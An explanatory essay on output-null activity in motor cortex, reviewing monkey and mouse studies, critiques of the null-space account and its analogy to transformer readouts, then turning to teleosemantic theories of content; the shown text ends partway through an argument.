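# Output-null activity in motor cortex and transformers: does activity that nothing reads represent anything?

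## Readouts, null spaces and the question of content

Output-null activity is activity in a population of neurons that can change without changing what a particular target, such as a muscle, receives from that population. Neuroscientists use the term mostly for motor cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer most directly involved in driving voluntary movement, to explain how it can be active without producing movement. In a common laboratory task, a monkey sees where to reach but must wait for a signal before moving. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020) reviews recordings in which motor cortex firing during this delay, while the arm is still, varies with the direction, distance and speed of the coming reach. Activity that is specific to a coming movement and occurs before it starts is called preparatory activity.

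According to *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, preparatory activity appears not only in motor cortex but also in the cerebellum, the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps aim the eyes) and even the last interneurons of the spinal cord, one step from the cells that drive the muscles. Something must keep this activity from moving the body. For saccades, the quick jumps of the eye, the oldest explanation is that a brainstem circuit acts as a switch, blocking the command until it is time to move. For the arm, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed a different mechanism in *Cortical activity in the null space*. They point out that synapses do not change radically within milliseconds, so the cortex cannot simply disconnect from the muscles and reconnect. They found that while the monkey holds still, the changes in cortical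 activity cancel out at the level of the muscles.

The proposal also bears on the philosophical question of what neural activity represents. On one familiar view, it represents only what something downstream reads from it. Preparatory activity seems to be a clear case of the brain representing a future action, yet almost none of it reaches the muscles, the most obvious downstream target.

### From firing rates to a readout

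Linear algebra gives "cancel" an exact meaning here. Suppose an experimenter records N neurons and counts each one's spikes in a short window, say 10 milliseconds. The N counts are the coordinates of a point **n** in an N-dimensional space, with one dimension for each neuron. The point moves as the activity changes.

A readout is a mapping from this point to what a target receives. In the simplest case it is a weighted sum, and for several targets at once it takes the form

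**m** = W**n**,

where **m** is a list of k numbers (the drive to each of k muscles, for example) and each row of the matrix W holds the weights with which one muscle adds up the neurons. Real muscles are not this simple. The spinal cord sits in between, and neither its cells nor the muscle fibres respond linearly, so W is at best a good approximation.

The null space of W is the set of all changes **v** for which W**v** = 0. Adding such a change to any state **n** does not change the output, because W(**n** + **v**) = W**n** + W**v** = W**n**. The row space of W is the set of all weighted combinations of its rows, and it lies at right angles to the null space. Any change in activity therefore splits, in exactly one way, into a part in the row space and a part in the null space, and the target receives only the row-space part. Directions in the row space are called output-potent dimensions,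 and those in the null space are called output-null dimensions.

If the k rows of W are linearly independent, the row space has k dimensions and the null space has the remaining N − k. For an arm, the null space is large. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of muscles in the arm and hand at about thirty, and the number of neurons in motor cortex and neighbouring areas that influence them in the millions. These counts somewhat overstate the room for output-null activity, because neurons do not vary independently. According to Vyas and colleagues, ten or twenty dimensions often capture nearly all the variance in recordings of a hundred neurons. That can still be more dimensions than a simple movement needs.

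### Two neurons and a muscle

In an example with two neurons, both fire at 20 spikes per second at rest, so the state is (20, 20). A muscle receives their sum, so W is a single row, (1, 1), and the muscle's input is 40. When the animal prepares to reach left, the first neuron speeds up and the second slows down, giving (30, 10). When it prepares to reach right, they do the opposite, giving (10, 30). Both neurons change their firing rates by half in each case, but the muscle's input stays at 40, so the changes don't affect the muscle.

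Adding (15, 5) to the resting state makes a change with both a potent part and a null part. The potent part has to lie along the weights (1, 1), so both of its entries are the average of 15 and 5, giving (10, 10). The remainder, (5, −5), adds up to zero and is the null part. The muscle receives 20 more than at rest, all of it from the potent part.

Suppose the same two neurons also have a second target, which the first neuron excites and the second inhibits, so that it receives their difference rather than their sum.

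| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Muscle (sum) | Second target (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Preparing left | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Preparing right | 10 | 30 | 40 | −20 |
| Rest plus (15, 5) | 35 | 25 | 60 | 10 |

The second target has weights (1, −1), so it responds most strongly to changes in the direction that is null for the muscle. The three states that each give the muscle a steady 40 differ only in that direction, so the second target receives a different input from each. It does not respond to a change of (10, 10), although that change alters the muscle's input. Whether a change in activity is null therefore depends on the target, and a claim that activity is output-null is incomplete unless it specifies the output.

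Null activity can involve large changes in firing, and in the example these are larger than many potent changes would be. The difference between (30, 10) and rest lies in the null space, but the state (30, 10) itself does not, because it sends the muscle 40.

Neuroscientists define null dimensions for different targets. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* raises the possibility that many patterns in premotor cortex, an area in front of primary motor cortex, would evoke the same activity in primary motor cortex. Those patterns would differ only in directions that are null for primary motor cortex, rather than for muscles. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, the potent dimensions are the ones that best match activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, and "movement-null" means orthogonal to those. The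 definition also depends on timing, because a change in activity that has no immediate effect on a muscle may affect it a moment later, as the circuit's activity evolves.

Brain-computer interfaces show most clearly that nullness depends on the target. In these interfaces, a computer turns the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movements. The experimenter chooses W and so knows it exactly. Hennig and colleagues recorded 85 to 94 neural units in each of three monkeys and kept the ten dimensions that captured the largest shared modulations. Two of the ten set the cursor's velocity and the other eight were null. In each experiment, they then switched the monkey to a second mapping with a different pair of potent dimensions. A direction of activity could therefore go from null to potent because the experimenters had changed the program.

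In the same experiment, the null part of the monkeys' neural activity depended on the potent part closely enough that Hennig and colleagues could predict the first from the second. Null dimensions therefore can't be assumed to vary independently, even though the algebra allows any null activity to accompany a given potent activity. The hypothesis that the brain picks whichever pattern requires the fewest spikes predicted the null activity poorly, with an error of 73 per cent on a scale where 100 is a complete mismatch.

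### Exact and approximate null spaces

In the example the cancellation was perfect because the two weights were equal. If the muscle instead weights the first neuron at 1.1, it receives 42 at rest, 43 when the animal prepares left and 41 when it prepares right. An exact null direction still exists, (1, −1.1), but the preparatory activity no longer lies quite along it, so preparation changes the muscle's input by 1. A step of the same size in the most potent direction would change the input by about 21. If the muscle contracts only when its input passes 45, the leak has no effect on the arm, but something more sensitive than the muscle could detect it.

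Singular values are a standard way to grade directions in the space of activity. Any matrix W has a set of perpendicular directions in that space, each with a singular value that gives the size of W's response to a step of length one in that direction. An exactly null direction has a singular value of zero. A direction with a small but non-zero singular value is approximately null. The target responds to it weakly, but a large enough change along it will have a large effect. Whether such a direction counts as unread depends partly on the choice of threshold, and that choice matters a good deal for any philosophical conclusions drawn from calling it unread.

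With real muscles, researchers can't observe W directly, so they estimate it by using regression to predict muscle activity from neural activity. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on the paper by Kaufman and colleagues with the same main title, objects that the resulting weights may have nothing to do with actual connections. Neurons and muscles can be active together because both receive a common input. He notes that neurons in primary motor cortex correlate with arm muscles even when the standard test for a fast connection, which averages muscle activity around each spike, finds none. If the estimated W is wrong, so is the estimated null space, and activity that looks null may not be. The finding could still be correct, but the claim that activity is null is weaker for a monkey's muscles than for a cursor.

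### The same structure in a transformer

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, do not have this problem, because every weight can be inspected. A transformer works on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a vector with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which every layer reads through a linear projection and writes to by adding its result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes what attention heads and MLP layers add. An attention head takes information from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and adds it to the current one. An MLP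 layer, which the primer calls a feed-forward block, multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

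The unembedding thus plays the role of the muscle's weights, and each later attention head or MLP layer is another target with its own weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can send different information to different later layers by placing it in different subspaces, and that what a layer writes stays in the stream unless another layer removes it. In the arm, having millions of neurons and only thirty muscles guarantees an enormous null space. But a vocabulary usually has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so N − k is negative and doesn't guarantee any null space. The unembedding may have no exact null space, only directions to which it responds very weakly.

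### Carrying information and having content

In the two-neuron example, if left and right targets are equally common, someone who records both cells can always tell which reach is coming. The pair carries one bit of information about the target, while the sum of their activity carries none. Neuroscientists often say that such a population "represents" the direction of the reach. Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) complain that the field has no unified framework for such talk, and they distinguish several things the word can cover. One is sensitivity, which concerns the relation between a response and a feature. Another is being functional, which means that something downstream in the brain uses the response. The preparatory state is sensitive to the target whether or not anything downstream uses it.

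Many things carry information, though. Smoke carries information about fire, and tree rings carry information about rainfall. Philosophers mean something more demanding by content, because a state with content can be wrong. Suppose that the neurons go to (30, 10) on one in ten of the trials with the target on the right, and to (10, 30) on one in ten of the trials with the target on the left. In terms of information, the only change is a drop from one bit to about 0.53, and no single trial counts as an error. To say that the population mistakenly represented a target on the right as being on the left, one needs some standard that the activity failed to meet, and the correlation does not supply it.

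It is also not easy to get the standard from causes alone. Suppose left targets produce (30, 10), and so do right targets in poor light. The state might represent "left", but it might instead represent "left, or right in poor light", in which case it is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates it with a mental symbol that can be caused by dogs or by blows to the head. Jerry Fodor answered in 1987 that one causal link can depend on another without the reverse holding. Blows to the head produce the symbol only because dogs do, but dogs would still produce it if the blows did not. Teleosemantic theories, such as those of David Papineau and Ruth Millikan, appeal instead to functions, meaning roughly what a state or the system that uses it is there to do. These answers disagree about cases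 like this one. A function often involves a user, and a user is a reader. A reader is any later process whose behaviour depends on the activity, whether a muscle, another brain area, the same circuit a moment later or a later layer of a network.

If we remove the second target from the example, only the muscle is left, and it receives 40 whatever the animal is preparing. The states (30, 10) and (10, 30) still differ, and an experimenter with electrodes can still tell left from right. If nothing else in the animal responds to this difference in activity, now or later, does the difference represent anything?

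On one view, content-by-readout, what activity represents depends at least partly on how readers use it, so a difference that no reader responds to represents nothing. On another, a state can get its content from something other than its present readers, such as its causes or its history, so it can represent a leftward reach while nothing reads it. On a third, the preparatory state is a starting point from which the circuit generates the reach, so it causes the movement but does not represent it.

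## How motor cortex prepares a movement without moving the muscles

For a long time, the standard view was that preparatory activity for an arm movement is a weak version of the activity that later drives the reach. In a commentary, Lebedev traces this view to work by Tanji and Evarts in 1976 and several later studies. On this view, motor cortex starts sending the command during the delay, but too weakly to make the muscles contract. In the two-neuron example, a muscle that contracts only when its input exceeds 45 would stay relaxed if preparation raised that input from 40 to 44.

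Many neurons in motor cortex respond differently during preparation and movement. A neuron can be most active while the monkey prepares to reach right and then most active while it reaches left, or it can stop responding once the arm moves. If preparatory activity were just a scaled-down movement command, the pattern across neurons would stay the same, and a neuron that fires most before rightward reaches would also fire most during them. A threshold may still help by keeping small amounts of preparatory activity from moving the muscles, but it does not explain why the pattern changes.

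A gate would instead block the command somewhere between the cortex and the muscles. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem gate saccades this way. They inhibit the circuit that generates saccades, and stop firing only when the combined input from the frontal eye fields (an area of cortex that helps control the eyes) and the superior colliculus is strong enough. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* cites evidence that the blocked activity could move the eyes if the gate were open. When a blink reflex silences the omnipause neurons, activity in the superior colliculus that is normally too weak to cause a saccade has some ability to drive one.

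Researchers looked for a similar gate inside the cortex for arm movements and did not find one. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* tested whether inhibitory neurons in primary motor cortex hold back its output during the delay. If they do, they should fire less once the movement starts, but the cells most likely to be inhibitory tended to fire more.

The spinal cord could also lower its gain during the delay, responding less to cortical input without blocking it completely. A general reduction would also weaken the commands that keep the monkey's hand on a central point while it waits, because they pass through the same cord. The preparatory activity in the last interneurons of the cord is evidence against a complete block higher up, but it does not rule out a partial reduction. Those interneurons might even be adjusting the gain of spinal reflexes.

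### Fitting a readout to the movement and applying it to the delay

The null-space explanation requires only that the changes in firing during the delay cancel out in their effect on the muscles, without a gate or a change of gain. To test this, Kaufman and colleagues recorded from primary motor cortex (M1) and dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) in two monkeys that made delayed reaches, some straight and some curved. Each dataset covered 27 or 108 different reaches and contained 107 to 197 units, where a unit is one neuron or a few whose signals could not be separated. They also recorded the electrical activity of the arm muscles.

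A regression on more than a hundred units has so many weights that it can fit noise, so they first reduced the number of dimensions in both sets of recordings. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of recordings varies most, to reduce the neural activity to six dimensions and the muscle activity to three. They then used regression to find the matrix W that best predicted the three muscle dimensions from the six neural ones. This W has three rows and six columns, so it divides the six-dimensional space into three output-potent and three output-null dimensions.

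They fitted W only on data from the movement. The muscles barely change their activity during the delay, so a regression that included the delay would have favored weights that turn preparatory activity into nearly nothing. The preparatory activity would then have been null partly because of how W was fitted. Fitting W on the movement alone made the delay a test of the null-space explanation. If preparatory activity had fallen mostly in the potent dimensions, W would have predicted muscle activity that did not occur, and the explanation would have failed.

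They measured the tuning ratio, which is the strength of preparatory tuning in the output-null dimensions divided by its strength in the output-potent dimensions. Tuning is how much the activity differs between one planned reach and another. If preparatory activity had no particular relation to the readout, its tuning would be about as strong in both sets of dimensions, and the ratio would be near 1.

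| Activity and target | Tuning ratio |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex to muscles, averaged over trials | 2.8 to 8.2 (mean 4.5) |
| Motor cortex to muscles, single trials | 2.1 and 2.7 |
| PMd to M1 | 2.3 |
| M1 to PMd | 1.1 |

In the averaged data, preparatory tuning was thus about four and a half times as strong in the null dimensions as in the potent ones. But if preparation pushed the muscles' input up on half of the trials and down on the other half, the average would show no change, even though the muscles would receive a disturbance on every trial. The single-trial ratios show that averaging alone does not produce the pattern. They are lower than most of the averaged ratios, as expected if noise on single trials spreads into null and potent dimensions alike and pulls the ratio towards 1.

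The ratio of 2.3 is for a different target, M1. Kaufman and colleagues looked for the patterns in PMd that predict M1 activity, and found that preparatory activity in PMd lay mostly in dimensions that are null for M1. This may explain why preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in PMd. When they tested whether preparatory activity in M1 is null for PMd, the ratio was only 1.1. This reverse comparison is a useful control, because a method that gave high ratios for any two connected areas should have given one in both directions.

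Kaufman and colleagues estimated that about 96 per cent of the effect came from cancellation across neurons, where increases in some neurons' activity offset decreases in others' and the sum stays steady. Most of the preparatory activity is therefore in neurons that do contribute to the readout. Activity could also be null without cancellation if the neurons active during preparation had weights close to zero, so that the muscles received little from them at any time. That would be a less interesting result, because it would mean only that some neurons prepare the movement and others move the arm.

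By their estimate, cancellation explained over 75 per cent of the reduction in output during preparation, which leaves up to a quarter to be explained by something else, such as a threshold or a change in spinal gain. The results were also weaker when they analysed the straight reaches alone. The reason may be statistical, since it is harder for the regression to separate potent dimensions from null ones when the set of movements is smaller and more uniform. Still, the stronger results depend on a varied set of reaches, including curved ones.

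### Avoiding the muscles and leaving the movement space

Kaufman's result shows only that preparatory activity stays out of the dimensions that drive the muscles. Preparation and movement could still share other dimensions. Suppose activity during movement varies along four dimensions, a, b, c and d, and only a and b drive the muscles. Preparatory activity along c and d would be null, even though activity also varies along c and d during the movement. Researchers at first understood the finding this way, and the leading models of motor cortex worked this way too.

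In 2016 a group that included Kaufman and Churchland reported the stronger result that preparatory activity hardly uses c and d either. It varies along other dimensions, e and f in this example, which show little activity once the arm moves. Preparation and movement occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, meaning sets of dimensions at right angles to each other. If this is right, Kaufman's result follows, because dimensions at right angles to the whole movement space are also at right angles to the part of it that drives the muscles. But Kaufman's result could hold without this stronger one.

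The group recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another, in M1 and the adjacent part of PMd, while the monkeys made delayed reaches to eight targets arranged in a circle. They compared 300 milliseconds of the delay with 300 milliseconds around the start of the movement. In each period, they measured how similar every pair of neurons was in its preferences among the eight targets. Across pairs, similarity during preparation explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in similarity during movement. Yet most neurons were active in both periods, and the group found no sign of separate classes of preparation neurons and movement neurons.

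They then found the ten dimensions that best captured preparatory activity and the ten that best captured movement activity, and defined an alignment index:

A = (preparatory variance captured by the ten movement dimensions) / (preparatory variance captured by the ten preparatory dimensions).

An index of 1 would mean that the movement dimensions capture preparatory activity as well as any ten dimensions can, and 0 would mean that they capture none of it. In a space with a hundred or more dimensions, two small sets of directions are often close to orthogonal by chance, so a low index alone would be weak evidence of separation. To account for this, the group also computed the index for random sets of dimensions drawn from the space that the neural activity occupied. The index for the real data was close to zero and lower than for the random sets. It was also lower than in four existing models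 of motor cortex, three of which already kept preparatory activity out of the output-potent dimensions. A null space for the muscles therefore does not by itself produce the separation seen in the recordings.

Activity in the preparatory subspace predicts activity in the movement subspace, although the two are separate. A linear model used the state in two preparatory dimensions before the go signal to predict the state in four movement dimensions 100 milliseconds after the arm began to move. Its R² was 0.95 in one monkey and 0.97 in the other, where 1 is a perfect prediction. The model also worked on reaches left out of the fitting. In the quarter of a second between the go signal and the movement, differences in activity between planned reaches shrank in the preparatory dimensions and then grew in the movement dimensions, roughly as though the pattern had moved from one to the other.

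We would expect the near-perfect prediction if preparation sets up the movement, but also if preparatory and movement activity both got the target direction from a third source. The eight targets lie on a circle, so if activity in each period simply follows target direction, the states in each period will also tend to lie on something like a circle. A linear model can easily map one circle onto another, whether or not the first caused the second. The group's model, in which a switch passes the preparatory state to the movement dimensions just before the reach, shows that such a transfer is possible, but not what in the brain would operate the switch.

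The separation also creates a problem for Kaufman's method. A regression can learn how the muscles respond to a dimension only if activity varies along that dimension in the data. If activity in the preparatory dimensions barely changes during movement, movement data contain little information about how it would affect the muscles. The group reanalysed Kaufman's datasets and found the same separation, so the problem applies to the original result too. The muscles were quiet during the delay, which shows that preparatory activity did not move them then. It is harder to show that the same activity would also have had no effect during movement, with every gate open and every gain at its movement setting. The separation is not perfect, so movement data do contain some variation in the preparatory dimensions, but the estimate of W is probably least reliable in those dimensions, and the claim that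 preparatory activity is output-null depends on them.

### The same decomposition across the mouse brain

Recordings in mice show the pattern well beyond motor cortex and the arm. For *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich and colleagues recorded 15,406 units in 51 brain regions of 15 trained mice. Each mouse stood still on a wheel, watched a moving grating whose speed fluctuated, and had to lick a spout when there was a sustained increase in speed. The increase came 3 to 15.5 seconds after the grating began moving, so the mouse had to track the speed until then without licking. Its licks depended on evidence combined over only about the last quarter of a second.

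Khilkevich and colleagues found that before a lick, activity in secondary motor cortex lay mostly in the movement-null dimensions, defined relative to the brainstem nuclei for licking. Shortly after the lick began, the activity shifted into the movement dimensions. The same happened in every other region with preparatory activity that they could analyse, at almost the same time throughout the brain. They excluded regions whose activity could not predict activity in the licking nuclei well.

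The mouse recordings also show activity entering the null dimensions. A single 50-millisecond burst of fast motion was not enough to make a mouse lick, but outside the early visual areas it pushed activity along the main movement-null dimension. It did not push activity towards the main movement dimension in any group of regions. The researchers also recorded from the licking nuclei, which did not respond to these bursts, so they did not have to infer from a fitted W that the evidence had not reached them.

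In other respects the mouse result supports the null-space account less directly than the monkey result does. Because the mice made only one kind of movement, the analysis can show that activity before a lick differs from activity during it, but not that null dimensions distinguish one planned movement from another, as the tuning ratio does in monkeys. Many of the 51 regions also have no direct route to the licking nuclei. When activity in such a region predicts activity in the nuclei well, the match reflects activity shared across the brain, and "null" means only that the preparatory pattern is unlike the movement pattern. For motor cortex, which sends signals to motor centres, "null" can mean that a real connection does not transmit the preparatory activity.

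### Gaze, attention and the population vector

Lebedev thinks the null-space finding may have a different cause. Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen during the delay and could look at the target only once they were allowed to reach. Where an animal is looking affects neurons in both PMd and M1, and some neurons in PMd respond to where it is attending rather than where it will reach. During the delay, a monkey looked at one place, attended at least partly to another and planned a reach. During the reach, its gaze, attention and arm movement were all directed at the same place. The change in tuning between the delay and the reach might reflect this shift and have nothing to do with holding the arm still.

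Gaze alone can't explain preparatory tuning in this task, because the eyes were on the same central point for every target. But gaze could affect the estimate of W. The eyes probably moved to the target during the reach, so gaze-related activity would have varied along with muscle activity. The regression could have treated some of that gaze-related activity as driving the muscles and wrongly counted its dimensions as potent. Those dimensions would have been quiet during the delay, when gaze did not vary, and the tuning ratio would have been too high.

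The curved reaches are some evidence against the gaze explanation. A monkey presumably looks at the same target whether its hand takes a straight or a curved path, but the two paths require different muscle activity. Gaze therefore predicts muscle activity poorly when the set of reaches includes curved ones, and best when every reach is straight. If gaze explained the results, one might expect them to be strongest for straight reaches, but Kaufman and colleagues found weaker results there. This comparison is inconclusive because the smaller number of reaches could also have weakened the result. Attention is harder to exclude, since it differs between targets during the delay and might itself produce some of the preparatory tuning.

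Lebedev's other piece of evidence comes from an older analysis of motor cortex by Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues. They assigned each neuron a vector pointing in its preferred direction of movement, multiplied the vector by the neuron's firing rate and added up the results to get the population vector. Lebedev points out that this is a weighted sum of firing rates, like Kaufman's calculation, but its outputs are the coordinates of a direction in space instead of the muscles. Georgopoulos and colleagues found that, during the delay, the population vector pointed in the direction of the coming reach. If preparatory activity were null for this readout, the vector should have shrunk to nearly zero.

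The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a vector's direction doesn't depend on its length. A tuning ratio of 4.5 leaves some preparatory tuning in the potent dimensions, and a small remainder can still point in the correct direction. In the earlier example of imperfect cancellation, preparation changed the muscle's input by only 1, but the sign of that change distinguished left from right. Lebedev says it is unclear how large the potent part was in Georgopoulos's recordings, and suggests running Kaufman's analysis on them.

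The weights also differ. Georgopoulos chose vectors that describe where the hand goes, while Kaufman fitted weights that predict what the muscles do. A pattern can be null for one set of weights and potent for the other, just as the second target in the two-neuron example responded to changes that cancelled at the muscle. The population vector shows that an experimenter can recover the direction of the coming reach from activity during the delay, but not that the muscles receive that direction.

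Eye movements also complicate Georgopoulos's result. His monkeys could look anywhere, and they may have looked at the target during both the delay and the reach. If so, similar gaze in the two periods could have made neural tuning look more similar than it was, and the population vector could partly have followed the eyes. Lebedev raises this possibility alongside the other and does not choose between them. He proposes an experiment that would help, in which the monkey keeps its eyes fixed throughout the delay and the reach so that gaze cannot change between them.

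### Whether the fitted weights are connections

Even with gaze controlled, W would still come from correlation, which a common input could produce without any connection. Lebedev adds an example from brain-computer interfaces. A decoder that predicts a monkey's leg movements from cortical activity during forward walking typically fails when the monkey walks backward. If it had captured the real path from cortex to muscle, it should have kept working. He argues that it is therefore not very surprising when a W fitted on reaching produces no meaningful output for a period of standing still.

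Kaufman and colleagues checked that their W could predict muscle activity for reaches left out of the fitting. This shows that the weights capture something stable about reaching. But Lebedev points out that the test does not rule out a common input, which could be just as stable.

The size of the tuning ratio is a better reply. If the readout had failed to carry over from movement to delay, its outputs would be wrong but not especially small, and preparatory tuning would be spread about evenly over potent and null dimensions. The ratios in the averaged data were all well above 1, with a mean of 4.5. Lebedev concedes that he finds it more surprising that the null space contains the larger signal. But the ratios are less surprising if preparation and movement use separate dimensions for reasons unrelated to the muscles. The 2016 group suggested, for instance, that separate subspaces might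 make it easier for one population to learn two different computations. Preparatory activity would then still be output-null, but as a side effect of this separation rather than as a way to keep the arm still.

The most secure finding from the monkey data is that activity in motor cortex during the delay is largely unlike the activity that accompanies muscle contraction. It is also plausible that the muscles would not respond to the preparatory pattern even if nothing else held it back, since motor cortex reaches the motor neurons over only one or two synapses. None of these recordings tests this directly, because none involved changing cortical activity along a preparatory dimension and watching the muscles.

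### Pursuit eye movements and gain

Preparation seems to work differently in another part of the motor system. In smooth pursuit, the eyes follow a moving object at about its own speed. Timothy Darlington and Stephen Lisberger, in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied a region of the frontal eye fields. Damaging or inactivating this region makes pursuit much slower. Neurons there increase their firing while a monkey stares at a stationary spot and expects a target to start moving, before its eyes move.

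Darlington and Lisberger propose that the output of this region sets the gain of pursuit, that is, how strongly the eyes respond to visual motion. In its simplest form the idea is a multiplication:

eye velocity = g × v,

where v is the motion that the monkey sees and g is a gain that depends on activity in the region. While the spot is still, v is zero, and the eyes stay still however high g becomes. When the target starts to move, a high gain makes the eyes respond more strongly.

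To measure the gain during the wait, the researchers moved the spot at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds and recorded how much the eyes followed. The eyes responded more strongly the longer the monkey had been waiting, and preparatory firing rose over the same period. In blocks where most targets were fast, the eyes reached an average of 3.02 degrees per second in response to this test movement, against 2.27 in blocks where most were slow. Preparatory firing was also stronger when the monkeys expected fast targets. The gain rose for motion in every direction, but most for motion in the expected direction. Firing and gain matched closely, but the researchers measured them in separate sessions, so they could not compare the two trial by trial.

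They also applied a version of Kaufman's test. They fitted a linear readout to neural activity at the start of pursuit in eight directions, and it predicted eye velocity fairly accurately in a separate set of trials. They then applied the readout to activity during the wait before pursuit. For the arm, such a readout produces little output during preparation. For the eyes, it predicted movement at 2.9 degrees per second, on average in the direction of the coming target, although the eyes were still. The main direction of preparatory activity lay at 65 degrees to the main direction of pursuit activity. Two random directions among the 160 units used in this calculation would almost always be close to 90 degrees apart, so the overlap is greater than chance but far from complete.

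In the published reviews, the reviewers doubted that this was a fair comparison with the arm. They objected that Darlington and Lisberger had fitted the readout in one task and tested it in another, rotated the neurons' direction preferences, and sometimes counted the same neuron as several. Darlington and Lisberger replied that they needed two tasks because their monkeys could prepare a direction only in blocks where the direction was always the same. They also added two analyses, one that used a single data point per neuron and one that fitted and tested the readout within a single task without rotation, and their conclusion held in both. One reviewer still thought the results largely fit the null-space account, as long as the angle need not be exactly 90 degrees. That reading fairly describes the 65-degree angle, but it does not explain the false prediction of movement, which Darlington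 and Lisberger regard as their strongest evidence.

Electrical stimulation of this region makes the eyes move smoothly even when nothing in view is moving. This fits the gain account less well, because a pure gain signal should not move the eyes under those conditions. Darlington and Lisberger suspect that stimulation forces activity through connections to the brainstem in a way that natural firing does not. If so, stimulation is a weaker guide to what a region normally contributes, for the arm as well as the eye.

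If the gain account is right, a linear readout can mislabel activity in a way that Lebedev did not consider. The regression classes part of the preparatory activity as potent because it correlates with eye movement during pursuit, but the same activity has no effect on the eyes while the spot is still. Whether a dimension is null can therefore depend on another input as well as on the target and the moment. A fixed W cannot capture this, because it assigns each dimension the same effect under all conditions.

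None of this overturns Kaufman's result for the arm, where the preparatory activity did fall mostly outside the fitted readout. Darlington and Lisberger accept the null-space explanation for arm movements and suggest why pursuit differs. Motor cortex connects so directly to the motor neurons that it may be hard to keep its activity from affecting them without cancellation, whereas in pursuit the drive to move comes from visual motion, through another area. They expect different motor systems to combine gates, gains and null spaces in different proportions. The arm may well combine mechanisms too, since cancellation leaves up to a quarter of the reduction in output unexplained, and a change of gain in the spinal cord could account for that part.

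## The view that content is fixed by what reads the activity

While a monkey waits to move, little of its preparatory activity reaches the muscles. If the content of activity depends on what reads it, the content of this activity must come from another reader, or from what the muscles later do with its effects. Neuroscientists and philosophers have given different reasons for thinking content depends on readers.

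deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, imagine two neurons in the middle temporal area, a part of visual cortex that responds to motion. The two respond identically to every stimulus, but one of them has no axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output to other cells. An experimenter could learn as much about the stimulus from either neuron. But if the neuron without an axon represents anything, they argue, it does so "only for the experimentalist".

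They say that a signal must have both content and function to be a representation. By content they mean the information the signal carries, so content in their sense does not require the possibility of error. Function is the effect the signal can have on cognition and behaviour. A signal can also have a function without carrying information. In another of their examples, a neuron fires steadily ten times a second and keeps a circuit synchronised. The circuit fails without it, but its firing is unrelated to anything the animal senses or does, so they count it as part of the computation but not the representation.

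Output-null activity is more like deCharms and Zador's example of a neuron that other cells read only in part. The neuron is tuned to complex features of sounds, but while the animal sleeps, its signal does nothing except trigger a startle reflex at any loud noise. An electrode would still pick up the neuron's detailed responses to different sounds, but they say that for the sleeping animal, the signal indicates only that a loud noise has begun.

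### Success as the standard of correctness

These examples do not explain how a representation can be wrong. Consumer-based theories of content do, and the best-known version comes from Ruth Millikan's 1989 paper "Biosemantics". The course notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* begin with her objection to theories that identify content with whatever causes a state under statistically normal conditions, which is that these causes vary too much. Sunburn, exertion, overheating and embarrassment, for example, are all normal causes of a red face.

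Millikan looks instead at what uses the representation. Some bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, a bacterium that swims the way its magnetosome points goes north and down, away from the oxygen-rich water near the surface. The magnetosome responds to magnetism, not oxygen, but swimming the way it points helps the bacterium only if there is oxygen-free water in that direction. On Millikan's theory, the magnetosome therefore represents the direction of oxygen-free water. If a nearby bar magnet makes the bacterium swim up towards the surface, the magnetosome has misrepresented that direction.

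Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same rule to the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. He adopts Millikan's distinction between the producer of a call and its consumers, the monkeys that respond to it. The call is true when their response would be appropriate. If they respond by taking the kind of cover that protects against eagles, the call means that an eagle is near, even if the caller has mistaken a harmless bird for one. Other teleological theories put more weight on the producer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* defines the family broadly enough to include both kinds.

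The rule also gives an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose, as before, that in the two-neuron example both left targets and right targets in poor light produce the state (30, 10). If some reader responds to this state by starting a leftward reach, and the animal is rewarded only when the target is on the left, then the state represents a target on the left. It is wrong when a right target in poor light produces it, however often that happens.

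### From the same input to the same content

Most of this work is older than the null-space finding, but the argument extends to null spaces in a few steps:

1. A representation guides a consumer, which means that what the consumer does depends on it.
2. The content of the representation for that consumer is the condition under which what the consumer does succeeds.
3. If two states give a consumer the same input, then in the same circumstances it does the same thing in response to both.
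4. The same behaviour in the same circumstances succeeds under the same condition.
5. So two states that give a consumer the same input have the same content for it.
6. Two states that differ only in a consumer's null space give it the same input. The difference between them therefore adds no content for that consumer.

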